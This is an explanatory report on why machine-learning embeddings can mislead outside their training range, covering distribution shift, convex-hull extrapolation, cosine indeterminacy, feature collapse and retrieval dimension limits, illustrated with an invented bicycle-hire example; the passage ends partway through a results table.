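# Embedding risk in machine-learning models: when learned similarities fail outside the range of the training data

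## What an embedding is, and what it means to leave the training data

A machine-learning model learns from past cases, called its training data, to make predictions about new ones. The cases may be photographs, patients, molecules or days of weather. Many models turn each case into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and give similar predictions to cases whose embeddings are close together. The training data determine which cases are close together, and those data come from particular years, places and conditions. Embedding risk is the risk that a prediction is wrong because the model relies on a learned similarity that does not hold for the new case.

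### Cases as lists of numbers

The simplest way to represent a word for a computer is a one-hot code, a long row of zeros with a single 1 in the position assigned to that word. These codes don't show which words are similar, because every word is equally far from every other. *The many faces of deep learning* (Vicente, 2019) gives the example that a potato and a bathtub are as similar in this form as a horse and a zebra. An embedding replaces the long row with a shorter list of decimal numbers, which the model adjusts during training until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists.

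Which items an embedding places close together depends on the task. Google's teaching page *Embeddings* compares a model that suggests dishes by time of day with one that separates vegetarian food from the rest. Cereal and breakfast sausage would probably be close together in the first model and far apart in the second. Word embeddings often have 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers, and people can seldom say what any single number represents.

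In an invented example, a city's bicycle-hire scheme uses a model to predict how many bicycles people will hire on a given day. The model represents each day by two numbers, called its embedding. The training data contain three days, and the new day, a mild Sunday, has the embedding (3, 4).

| Training day | Embedding | Hires | Distance to the new day | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
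| Mild, dry Saturday | (4, 3) | 800 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 24 |
| Hot, dry Saturday | (6, 8) | 1,200 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Wet Monday | (12, 5) | 300 | 9.06 | 0.86 | 56 |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. For the mild Saturday it is √((3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²), or about 1.41. The dot product multiplies the numbers position by position and adds the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The cosine divides the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths, here 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so it measures only how closely their directions match.

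Each measure ranks a different day as the most similar. The wet Monday has the largest dot product because its vector is long. Google's *supervised similarity* warns that this effect can skew comparisons in practice, because items that occur very often in the training data, such as popular videos, tend to get long vectors. If the designer scales every vector to length 1, the dot product equals the cosine, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, and all three measures rank the cases in the same order.

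A nearest-neighbour model predicts directly from such a table. The two closest days by distance are the Saturdays, which average 1,000 hires. Weighting days by one divided by their distance gives a prediction of about 888. A model that copied the most similar day by dot product would predict 300.

Closeness between embeddings affects a neural network's predictions much as it affects those of a nearest-neighbour method, even though the network usually does not look up neighbours. In a common design, the last step multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the results. The predictions for two cases can then differ by no more than the distance between their embeddings times the Euclidean norm of the weight vector. Two cases with identical embeddings must therefore get identical predictions, however much the cases differ in reality.

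### Inside and outside the training range

The training range consists of the times, places and conditions that the training data cover. Interpolation is prediction inside that range, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. If the bicycle data cover one city from 2019 to 2024, filling in a missing week in 2022 is interpolation, while making predictions for 2027 or for another city is extrapolation.

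Two different things can change when a model is used outside the range of its training data. X stands for the inputs (weather, day of the week) and Y for the outcome (the number of hires). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns software that estimates what students know, starts from the identity P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X). The probability of a certain kind of day with a certain number of hires equals the probability of that kind of day times the probability of that many hires on such a day.

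In an input shift, usually called covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The shift can happen over time, as when a run of summers has more very hot days than the training years had but people respond to heat as they always did. It can also come from new conditions, as when snow first falls in a city whose training data contain no snow. Snow would have kept riders at home in earlier years too, but the model could not learn this from its data.

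In a relation shift, which researchers call concept shift or concept drift, P(Y | X) itself changes. This can happen over time, as when the city builds cycle lanes and a mild Saturday that used to bring 800 hires now brings 1,400. It can also happen when conditions change, as when a bus strike doubles hires on an ordinary weekday with ordinary weather. In medicine, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) notes that revised treatment protocols can change outcomes for patients with the same recorded features. The paper also holds that the two kinds of shift occur together more often than not in healthcare, and that remedies for either one alone cannot deal with the combination.

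The kind of shift depends partly on what the model takes as input. A bus strike changes the relation only because the model has no input for strikes. If it had one, the first strike day would be a new kind of input, like the first snowfall.

Inputs that never occurred in training pose a further difficulty. Nobody knows how many bicycles the city would have hired out at 42 °C under the old conditions, so nobody can say whether the relation at 42 °C has changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of relation shift can take arbitrary values for such inputs. They instead pair new cases mostly with nearby old ones, using optimal transport, a method for moving one cloud of points onto another with the least total movement. Input shift is then essentially the average distance within the pairs, and relation shift is the average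 difference between the paired cases' outcome distributions. A model's error on the new cases can exceed its error on the old ones by at most a multiple of the input shift plus a multiple of the relation shift. The multipliers depend on how steeply the model's output and the error measure can change. The theory applies equally well to distances between raw inputs or between embeddings, but with embeddings, how much of a change counts as relation shift depends on the similarity that the model has learned.

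### Embedding risk and its two forms

"Embedding risk" has no settled technical use, so this report uses it as a descriptive label. Two related terms have different meanings. Munson's *Builtin vs. auxiliary detection of extrapolation risk* compares four ways of estimating whether a classifier is extrapolating, whatever the cause of any error. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in the security organisation OWASP's list of risks, concerns the security of systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers.

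One form of embedding risk arises when a model places unlike cases close together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise only the handwritten digits 0 to 5. It classified an 8 as a 3 because it could only assign images to the digits it had learned. The 8 lay closer to some of the 2s than to any of the 3s, which hinted that something was wrong. Across all the unfamiliar digits, the paper's distance-based score reached an AUC of 0.89, meaning that it ranked a random unfamiliar digit as stranger than a random familiar one 89% of the time. In the extreme case, called feature collapse, a model gives nearly the same embedding to inputs that differ in important ways, so distances between embeddings don't reveal the problem.

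In the other form, the original placement was correct when the training data ended. The model had rightly learned that two mild Saturdays belonged together, but then the buses stopped running, and the second Saturday had twice as many hires as the first.

This second kind of failure is much harder to notice in advance, because a relation shift can leave the inputs unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm checks batches of new inputs, without their outcomes, for input shifts that reduce accuracy, since many input shifts do no harm. Its guarantee against false alarms shows the limit of any alarm that uses only inputs. As long as the new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones, the alarm sounds with probability at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the false-alarm rate the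 user has chosen and K is the number of calibration batches. With α at 5% and 99 batches, that is 6%. The bound holds whatever has happened to the outcomes, so if the input distribution stays the same, even a relation shift that made every prediction wrong would set off the alarm no more often than that. Detecting such a shift requires outcomes from after the change, or knowledge of the change from some other source.

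### The dispute over the word "extrapolation"

In an older sense, extrapolation meant predicting the future of a random process from its past, and interpolation meant filling in values between observations. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) traces this usage to Kolmogorov in 1941 and Wiener in 1949. Various research communities later defined the distinction geometrically. A new case is interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it lies outside. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In general, it consists of every weighted average of the training points with nonnegative weights that add up to one.

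Balestriero and colleagues argue that under this definition practically every prediction from high-dimensional data is an extrapolation. A point lies outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions. They cite a 1988 theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. With fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull approaches zero as *d* grows. At 100 dimensions that threshold is roughly 11 trillion points.

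Real data may not fill the space. Photographs, for instance, may lie on a curved surface that a few numbers could describe. To test whether such data need fewer samples to keep new points inside the hull, the three researchers drew points from a single curved line that winds through many dimensions. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the whole curve.

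Interpolation also becomes rare among embeddings as more of their numbers are included. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number embeddings that a standard image network produces and kept a random selection of the numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since such networks classify new images very well, they conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed, and they call for better definitions of interpolation.

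Work on models that make decisions about people drew a different lesson from the same geometry, that models should disclose when they extrapolate. *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022) describes the hull as a dome and proposes that a model report when a new patient falls outside it, which would take negligible computation. A companion study from the same year found that models frequently extrapolate in this sense on a substantial portion of datasets, and that the consequences for society can be serious. Frequent extrapolation is a reason for disclosure if errors are more likely outside the hull. But where almost every patient falls outside, a doctor would learn little from the warning. It is most useful for records with few enough columns that a fair share of patients fall inside.

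In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepted Balestriero and colleagues' facts about high dimensions but disputed their choice of coordinates. A point halfway along a curve between two training points lies off the straight segment that joins them, and so outside their hull, but it lies inside once the curve is straightened. Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128-number embeddings of image classifiers into a few curved coordinates. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in those coordinates the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull.

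He then tested whether being inside the hull matters. With 16 coordinates, about half the test images lay inside, so he could compare them with those outside. Distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor of whether the classifier was right, and knowing whether an image was inside the hull did not reliably improve the prediction. One group of rather poor classifiers departed from this pattern for some distance measures.

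The two criteria can give conflicting results, as the bicycle data show. The new Sunday at (3, 4) lies outside the triangle formed by the three training days but is only 1.41 from the nearest of them. A day at (7, 5) would lie inside the triangle but 3.16 from the nearest training day, more than twice as far.

*Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) studied models that predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Chemists had often explained the accuracy of such models by assuming that new structures lay between the training structures. When the study summarised each atom's surroundings in two numbers, all the test cases lay inside the convex hull of the training data. With 10 to 20 numbers almost none did, yet the models needed these larger descriptions to reach their best accuracy. The density of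 training points around a test case was a much better guide to the error than whether the case lay inside the hull. Errors rose as the density fell, although the exact relationship varied with the material and the model.

Because of results like these, later work tends to measure how well the training data cover the neighbourhood of a new case, by density or distance. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) notes that the hull gives a yes-or-no answer, while a case just outside it may still get a trustworthy prediction. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) suggests the hull may be too conservative a limit on where to trust a learned model, and discusses enlarged versions of it. The older sense of extrapolation remains more useful for questions about later years, new places and changed conditions, because it refers to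 what the data cover in the world and does not depend on the coordinates.

One weakness of distance is that someone must choose the space in which to measure it. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) examined puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. For most of them, the distance to the nearest training puzzle did not reliably predict whether the model would succeed. According to the paper, this is likely because many of the test puzzles follow rules absent from training. An embedding shaped by the old rules may place such a puzzle close to a familiar one without capturing the rule that solves it.

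## How training decides which cases count as similar

A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training data. Training tends to keep a difference between two cases in the embedding if doing so lowers the loss, and may discard any other difference, including one that will matter later.

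Suppose that in the bicycle data, there are about 400 hires on both wet Saturdays and dry Mondays. A model trained only to predict hires can give both kinds of day the same embedding without losing any accuracy. If many offices later close on Mondays, hires on dry Mondays will fall while those on wet Saturdays stay the same. An engineer who then retrained only the model's last step could not correct the prediction for dry Mondays without making the one for wet Saturdays wrong.

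### What the loss preserves

A classifier usually computes a score for each class *k*, the dot product of the embedding *h* with a weight vector *w_k*, and turns the scores into probabilities. For an example whose correct class is *y*, the usual loss is

loss = −log [ exp(w_y · h) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h) ]

With the weight vectors fixed, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the embedding *h*, so its value midway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Moving the embeddings of two photographs with the same label to their midpoint therefore never raises their combined loss. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the score for the right class leads the score for the wrong one by 1 for one photograph and by 5 for another. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.007. At the midpoint both leads are 3, and the combined loss falls from 0.320 to 0.097. If one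 photograph shows a cat by day and the other a cat by night, merging their embeddings lowers the loss but removes the information that distinguishes day from night.

Late in training, the embeddings of each class can shrink towards a single point, a pattern called neural collapse (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025, *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*). Classifiers may also drop information that a person would consider essential. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) notes that a network can score better on its training data by relying on a misleading correlation and discarding much of the rest of the input.

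Contrastive training works on comparisons instead of class labels. In document search, for example, it raises the similarity between a query and the documents that answer it, relative to all other documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, use this common form of the loss:

L = −(1/M) Σ_i log [ Σ_{r in R_i} exp(sim(q_i, d_r)/τ) / Σ_{k in D} exp(sim(q_i, d_k)/τ) ]

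Here M is the number of queries, R_i is the set of documents relevant to query q_i, and D is the set of all documents. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to small differences in similarity. With one relevant and one irrelevant document and τ = 0.1, similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a loss of about 0.002, while equal similarities give 0.69. Training therefore has to separate the relevant document from the irrelevant one. But if two documents are relevant to exactly the same queries, exchanging their vectors leaves the loss unchanged, so the vectors need not distinguish them.

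Some contrastive methods preserve more information because they compare individual cases. The model learns to match an image with an altered copy of itself and to tell it apart from every other image, even one of the same class. Postels and colleagues list this among the ways to keep information that a classifier would drop. The designer still determines which differences the model ignores by choosing the alterations, because the model learns to ignore whatever they change, such as colour or cropping.

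### When training leaves the cosine undetermined

A loss can also fully determine a model's predictions without determining the similarity between its embeddings. Recommendation systems often predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. In the invented example below, a film service has two films and one user. The second row multiplies the first coordinate of each film vector by 3 and divides the user's first coordinate by 3. The third row instead divides the films' first coordinates by 3 and multiplies the user's by 3.

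| Version | Film A | Film B | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (6, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0 |
| Films stretched by 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, 2) | 8 and 4 | 0.8 |
| Films stretched by 1/3 | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | (18, 2) | 8 and 4 | −0.8 |

All three versions give the same predictions, but the films are unrelated in the first, very similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third. Stretching by a factor of *s* gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1.

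Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that a common training objective has exactly this freedom. Let X be a table of users and the items they have chosen. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Training minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The first term measures the error and the second penalizes large values. Both depend on A and B only through the product ABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹ gives ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. But the dot product of two item vectors changes from b_i b_jᵀ to b_i D⁻² b_jᵀ, and the lengths of the vectors change too, so their cosine depends on D, which the data do not determine. When the vectors have as many numbers as there are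 items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every pair of different items zero.

A second common objective replaces the penalty with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Stretching either set now increases its penalty, and the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. If the film example includes a second user at (6, −2), the vectors that give the same four predictions have the smallest total squared length when the films are at (2.45, 1.41) and (2.45, −1.41), where their cosine is 0.5. The penalty determines this value, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether such a unique cosine is the best measure of similarity in practice. They also report that the first objective, whose cosines are arbitrary, tends to predict held-out data better than the second.

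Steck and colleagues simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, so they knew which items belonged together. Three reasonable ways of rescaling the embeddings under one training objective produced very different similarities between items, and a second objective produced yet another set. Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because training often applies different penalties to different layers, but they did not test this.

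The freedom is harmless while the service uses the model only to predict scores, but it matters when someone uses the cosines for another purpose, such as listing "similar films" or judging how unfamiliar a new film is. Accurate score predictions don't show that the cosines are reliable for either use.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the training objective instead of the cosine. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching the vectors will usually change some of their lengths and so break the constraint. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions. Many contrastive methods already normalise during training, including CLIP, which matches images with captions. Bouhsine concedes that the warning holds for recommenders trained on plain dot products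 and for deep networks trained without the length constraint.

Normalisation does not always remove the freedom, although the reply claims it does. Scaled to length 1, the two films are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If we multiply their first coordinates by √1.8 and their second by √0.2, and divide the user vectors' coordinates by the same factors, the predictions don't change. Both films still have length 1, because (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. Bouhsine's proof assumes that a sum can be zero only if every term is zero, but here a positive and a negative term cancel. Adding a third film at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, and a large, varied catalogue will normally contain enough items to fix the cosines.

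Even a fully determined cosine similarity reflects only the comparisons made in training. Normalising embeddings to length 1 can also remove useful information. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that a network trained on small photographs of objects gave shorter embeddings to pictures of house numbers, which it had never seen. Normalising would erase this sign that the pictures were unfamiliar. The paper also found that a related method, which normalises the classifier's scores during training, left the embeddings with almost no variation in many directions.

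### Feature collapse and distance-aware models

Jimenez and Katzfuss illustrate feature collapse with a network that is trained only on pictures of cats and dogs and then given a picture of a mouse. In the earlier layers, the mouse is still far from the cats. By the last layer before the output, most of that difference is gone, and the network confidently labels the mouse a cat.

Distance-aware models are an attempt to prevent such confident errors. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) define a model as distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the distance between a new case and the training data. Ordinary classifiers lack this property because their confidence depends on how far an embedding lies from the boundaries between classes. An unfamiliar case far from every boundary gets a confident answer. Liu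 and colleagues replaced the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an embedding moves away from the training embeddings. That helps only if distances between embeddings reflect differences between cases, so they also wanted the embedding *h* to satisfy a two-sided bound:

L1 · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L2 · d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, and L1 and L2 are positive constants. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, since different inputs must stay some distance apart in the embedding. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the embedding.

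Spectral normalisation is the usual way to pursue this bound. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. During training, spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer stretches distances beyond a chosen limit. This alone gives only the upper bound. The lower bound also needs residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most α, with α below 1, it can cancel at most a share α of the distance between two inputs. Each layer then multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α.

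The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten layers with α = 0.5, the lower constant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the upper one is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The distance between two inputs could shrink by 99.9% without breaking the bound. With α = 0.1 the constants are 0.35 and 2.6, but each layer can barely change its input, which limits what the network can learn. The proof also assumes that the embedding has as many numbers as the input, while most networks compress their inputs. For these reasons Liu and colleagues call strict preservation of distance impossible in practice and probably undesirable, and aim for an approximate version. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) applies spectral normalisation only to the output layers of image models and acknowledges that its method enforces just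 the upper bound there.

Early tests were encouraging. For *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks with spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the density of training embeddings around each new image's embedding. Low density separated images of house numbers from photographs of the training classes with an AUC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary network's uncertainty. The gain was smaller, from 0.894 to 0.913, on photographs of other kinds of object, which are harder to tell apart from the training classes.

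Later tests suggest that spectral normalisation is only part of the explanation. Jimenez and Katzfuss found that it mainly postponed neural collapse to the final layer, and that earlier layers of an ordinary network were just as useful. They trained networks on handwritten digits and measured how well the density of the embeddings separated digits from pictures of clothing. A residual network scored 0.99 with or without spectral normalisation, so the task was too easy to show a difference. An older design without residual connections scored 0.93 from its last embedding and 1.00 from an earlier one, so it had kept the relevant information for several layers before losing it.

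*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) trained a small network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. Adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection raised the AUC for detecting house numbers from 0.544 to 0.628 when the detector was a set of output layers trained with labels. A second score, which used no labels, remained worse than chance on house numbers. On the five withheld classes it rose only from 0.456 to 0.505, about chance. The paper concludes that the second score depends on the quality of the network's learned features, and that making the network smoother does not fix it.

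A more basic objection, noted by Postels and colleagues, is that the bound requires a fixed measure of distance between inputs, d(x, x′), which is hard to choose for complex data. They add that spectral normalisation in effect uses ordinary Euclidean distance. In the bicycle data, recording temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius makes every temperature difference 1.8 times as large and can change which days are closest. Shifting a photograph of a fence sideways by half the gap between its posts changes many pixels but nothing important. Liu and colleagues require a "suitable" distance, such as similarity of meaning for sentences instead of the number of words that differ. But choosing a suitable distance means deciding in advance which differences matter, which the model is supposed to learn.

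Preserving every difference can also do harm. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* that two-sided constraints reduced feature collapse and improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple tasks. On harder tasks, such as those using slides of tissue samples, detection did not improve significantly. The constraints also made the networks less accurate on shifted data. Their explanation is that features irrelevant to the task may introduce misleading correlations. For example, a network trained on standard handwritten digits does worse on coloured ones if its embedding has to record colour.

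A model that reads digits should ignore colour, but one that sorts ripe fruit from unripe needs to use it. Training data cannot establish whether a model should ignore a difference unless they include cases in which it matters, and data from one period or place may include none.

### Entities that have no vector

Some models store a separate vector for each known person, product or place, rather than computing an embedding from its features. Training adjusts each vector to fit the facts about that entity. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses family relationships to show the limits of this design. Such a model learns vectors such that Alice + Parent ≈ Bob and Bob + Parent ≈ Charlie. If the vector for Grandparent is about twice the vector for Parent, then Alice + Grandparent ≈ Charlie, and the model correctly predicts that Alice is Charlie's grandparent.

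In a new family, David is Eve's parent and Eve is Frank's. A person who knows that a parent's parent is a grandparent can infer that David is Frank's grandparent. The model cannot, because it has no fitted vectors for David, Eve or Frank. Rocha and colleagues conclude that the model learned the geometry of the training examples but not the rule.

That conclusion is a little too strong for this example. If an engineer kept the relation vectors fixed and fitted vectors for the new people to their family's two parent links, the grandparent link would follow by the same addition as before. The relation vectors encode something like the rule, but the model needs further training before it can use them on new people.

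Rocha and colleagues limit their claim to models with a separate fitted vector for each entity, and name two designs that avoid the problem. ESBN keeps the embeddings of entities in a separate memory that the part learning the rule cannot access. GraIL uses only the pattern of links around the people in question, not their identities, so it works on entirely new families. It still scores each possible link with a fitted function, so its success on new families is a matter of degree. A model that computes embeddings from features, like the one for bicycle hire, can always produce a vector for a new case, but that vector may be in the wrong place.

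### Predictions as sums over training examples

One can write a neural network's prediction as a sum over its training examples. For a given input, the gradient lists how much the prediction would change if each weight in the network increased slightly. When training corrects the error on example x_n, it moves the weights along that example's gradient. The correction changes the prediction for another input x in proportion to K(x, x_n), the dot product of the two gradients. Adding up all the corrections over the whole of training gives a formula that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2020:

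final prediction for x = initial prediction for x − (1/N) Σ_n ∫ K_t(x, x_n) · e_n(t) dt

N is the number of training examples, t is the time since training began, and e_n(t) is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction for example n. With squared error, e_n(t) is twice the difference between the prediction and the true value. If training changes only the last layer of weights, K is the dot product of the two embeddings.

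Domingos's result applies to training in infinitely small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends it to the usual training methods, which take larger steps on random batches of data. For these methods, the formula gives the expected prediction, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. The proofs assume smooth networks, which rules out ReLU units, a very common component that outputs zero below a threshold, although some of the paper's experiments use them.

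Training can change which cases count as similar. In one experiment, a network had to distinguish points on a circle from points inside it. At the start of training, the 100 training points whose gradients were most similar to that of a chosen point were a mixture of both classes. By the end, most of the 100 most similar points shared its class.

The formula also suggests that if an input has little gradient similarity to any training example, training hardly changes the network's prediction from its random starting value. Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and measured the similarity between digits and letters, which the network had never seen. The similarity was uniformly low and showed no pattern by class. On printed digits, the same kind of network recognised 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy tended to be higher for printed digits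 that were more similar to the training digits.

In a smaller experiment, a network with six ReLU units learned a straight line from inputs between 0 and 1.98. One unit was active only for inputs above 2, so training never adjusted it. Above 2, it added its untrained output to the predictions, and the test error stayed higher than when all six units were active somewhere in the training range.

Low similarity to every training example is therefore a reason to doubt a prediction, but high similarity does not guarantee that the prediction is right, because a collapsed embedding can place an unfamiliar input close to the training examples. The formula also does not prove that networks must fail outside their training data. It holds for every model trained in this way, including a linear model that has learned a truly linear relationship and extrapolates it correctly over any distance.

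### Patterns that a vector is too short to express

The number of dimensions in an embedding also limits which documents a search can return together, whatever the training data. Suppose a search engine represents each document as a point on a circle and answers a query with the two documents closest to the query's own point on that circle. If four documents lie in the order A, B, C, D around the circle, a query can return only neighbouring pairs: A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A. No query can return A and C, or B and D. Further training can change the order, but every order leaves two of the six possible pairs that no query can return.

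Weller and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. They consider *n* documents and ask that, for every possible group of *k*, some query gives each document in the group a score at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. With vectors of length 1, the number of dimensions *d* must then satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of *k* documents. The proof is a packing argument. The queries for two different groups must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the queries do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, groups of 10 require at least 52 dimensions, groups of 100 at least 425 and groups of 1,000 at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096.

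In practice, embeddings need more dimensions than the theorem requires. Weller and colleagues had a computer adjust the vectors directly to fit every possible pair of documents. The vectors did not have to represent language or handle new queries, yet 100 documents still took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the theorem's 4. They estimate that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among about 250 million documents, but they got this figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond the small sizes they tested. Leading embedding models also failed a test they built from very simple sentences about who likes what.

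Most applications do not need every possible grouping, so far fewer dimensions can be enough. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) studies models that fill in missing facts, such as which films an actor appeared in. If no question has more than *c* correct answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to rank every correct answer above the wrong ones. For ten answers that is 21 dimensions, well below the 52 that Weller and colleagues require for groups of 10 among a million documents. The two results are compatible because the 21-dimensional solution allows the scores of right and wrong answers to differ very slightly. The paper leaves open whether ordinary training could find such a solution.

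An embedding can therefore represent all the groupings in its training data and still be unable to represent a new one. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this because they cover so few of the possible groupings. One search test that Weller and colleagues discuss has 3,357 queries, but its 325,000 documents could form about 7 × 10⁹¹ different groups of 20.

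## Why data from inside the range cannot settle what happens outside

Suppose the bicycle scheme's records cover days between 10 and 30 °C, and hires rise steadily from 500 to 1,100 over that range. On hotter days, hires might keep rising, level off, or fall as people stay indoors. All three fit the records equally well, so any prediction for 40 °C depends partly on something other than the data.

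Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, turn this observation into a theorem. They call two processes observationally equivalent on a training window if their outputs differ there by at most a small amount ε, measured as a root-mean-square difference over the training inputs. Outside the window the two can differ by any amount. A researcher collects *n* points from inside the window, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and uses some test to decide whether process P₁ or process P₂ produced them. Proposition 1 holds for every possible test:

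min_k Pr(the test picks P_k when P_k is true) ≤ Φ(√n · ε / (2σ))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The left side is the test's success rate in whichever of the two cases it handles worse. Cross-validation and the comparison of training errors both count as tests, because they use only points from the window. Cross-validation repeatedly trains the model on part of the data and scores it on the rest.

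The proof treats the *n* outcomes as one point in *n*-dimensional space. The noise scatters that point around one of two centres, depending on which process is true. No test is more accurate than choosing the nearer centre, and that choice is right with probability Φ(D/(2σ)), where D is the distance between the centres. Since D is typically at most √n · ε, the bound follows.

With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the bound is Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, so even the best test cannot guarantee being right more than about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 10,000 points, the bound rises to Φ(5), which is almost exactly 1 and so places no practical limit on the test. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is informative only while √n · ε is small compared with σ, so it is of little use for large samples or data with very little noise. The exception is a pair of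 processes that agree exactly inside the window, such as one that is always zero and one that is zero up to the edge and then climbs. In that case, ε is 0 and the bound stays at 50% for any number of points.

Proposition 1 differs from the better-known "no free lunch" theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996. Under that theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases. That result no longer applies if we assume that the world is reasonably smooth or simple, but Proposition 1 still holds, because both candidate processes can be smooth and simple. Data from just beyond the window, or knowledge of how the process works, can distinguish them.

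### Learning a sine wave from one cycle

The same paper's main example compares sin x with the polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!, which approximates it. Between −π and π, their root-mean-square difference is only 0.0016. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at 2π and about 796 at 3π. If the observations carried noise of 0.1, the best test on 128 random points could guarantee a correct choice between the two only 54% of the time.

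The experiment used 128 points without noise. As Aguilar and colleagues say, such data do distinguish the two functions, so Proposition 1 does not apply. The experiment instead shows how ordinary models continue a curve when nothing in training rewards the right continuation. The researchers trained two identical neural networks on the sine between −π and π, one with x as input and the other with sin x and cos x, and tested both between π and 3π. They also tested two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. The error is the average miss as a share of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%.

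| Model | Inputs | Error inside the window | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
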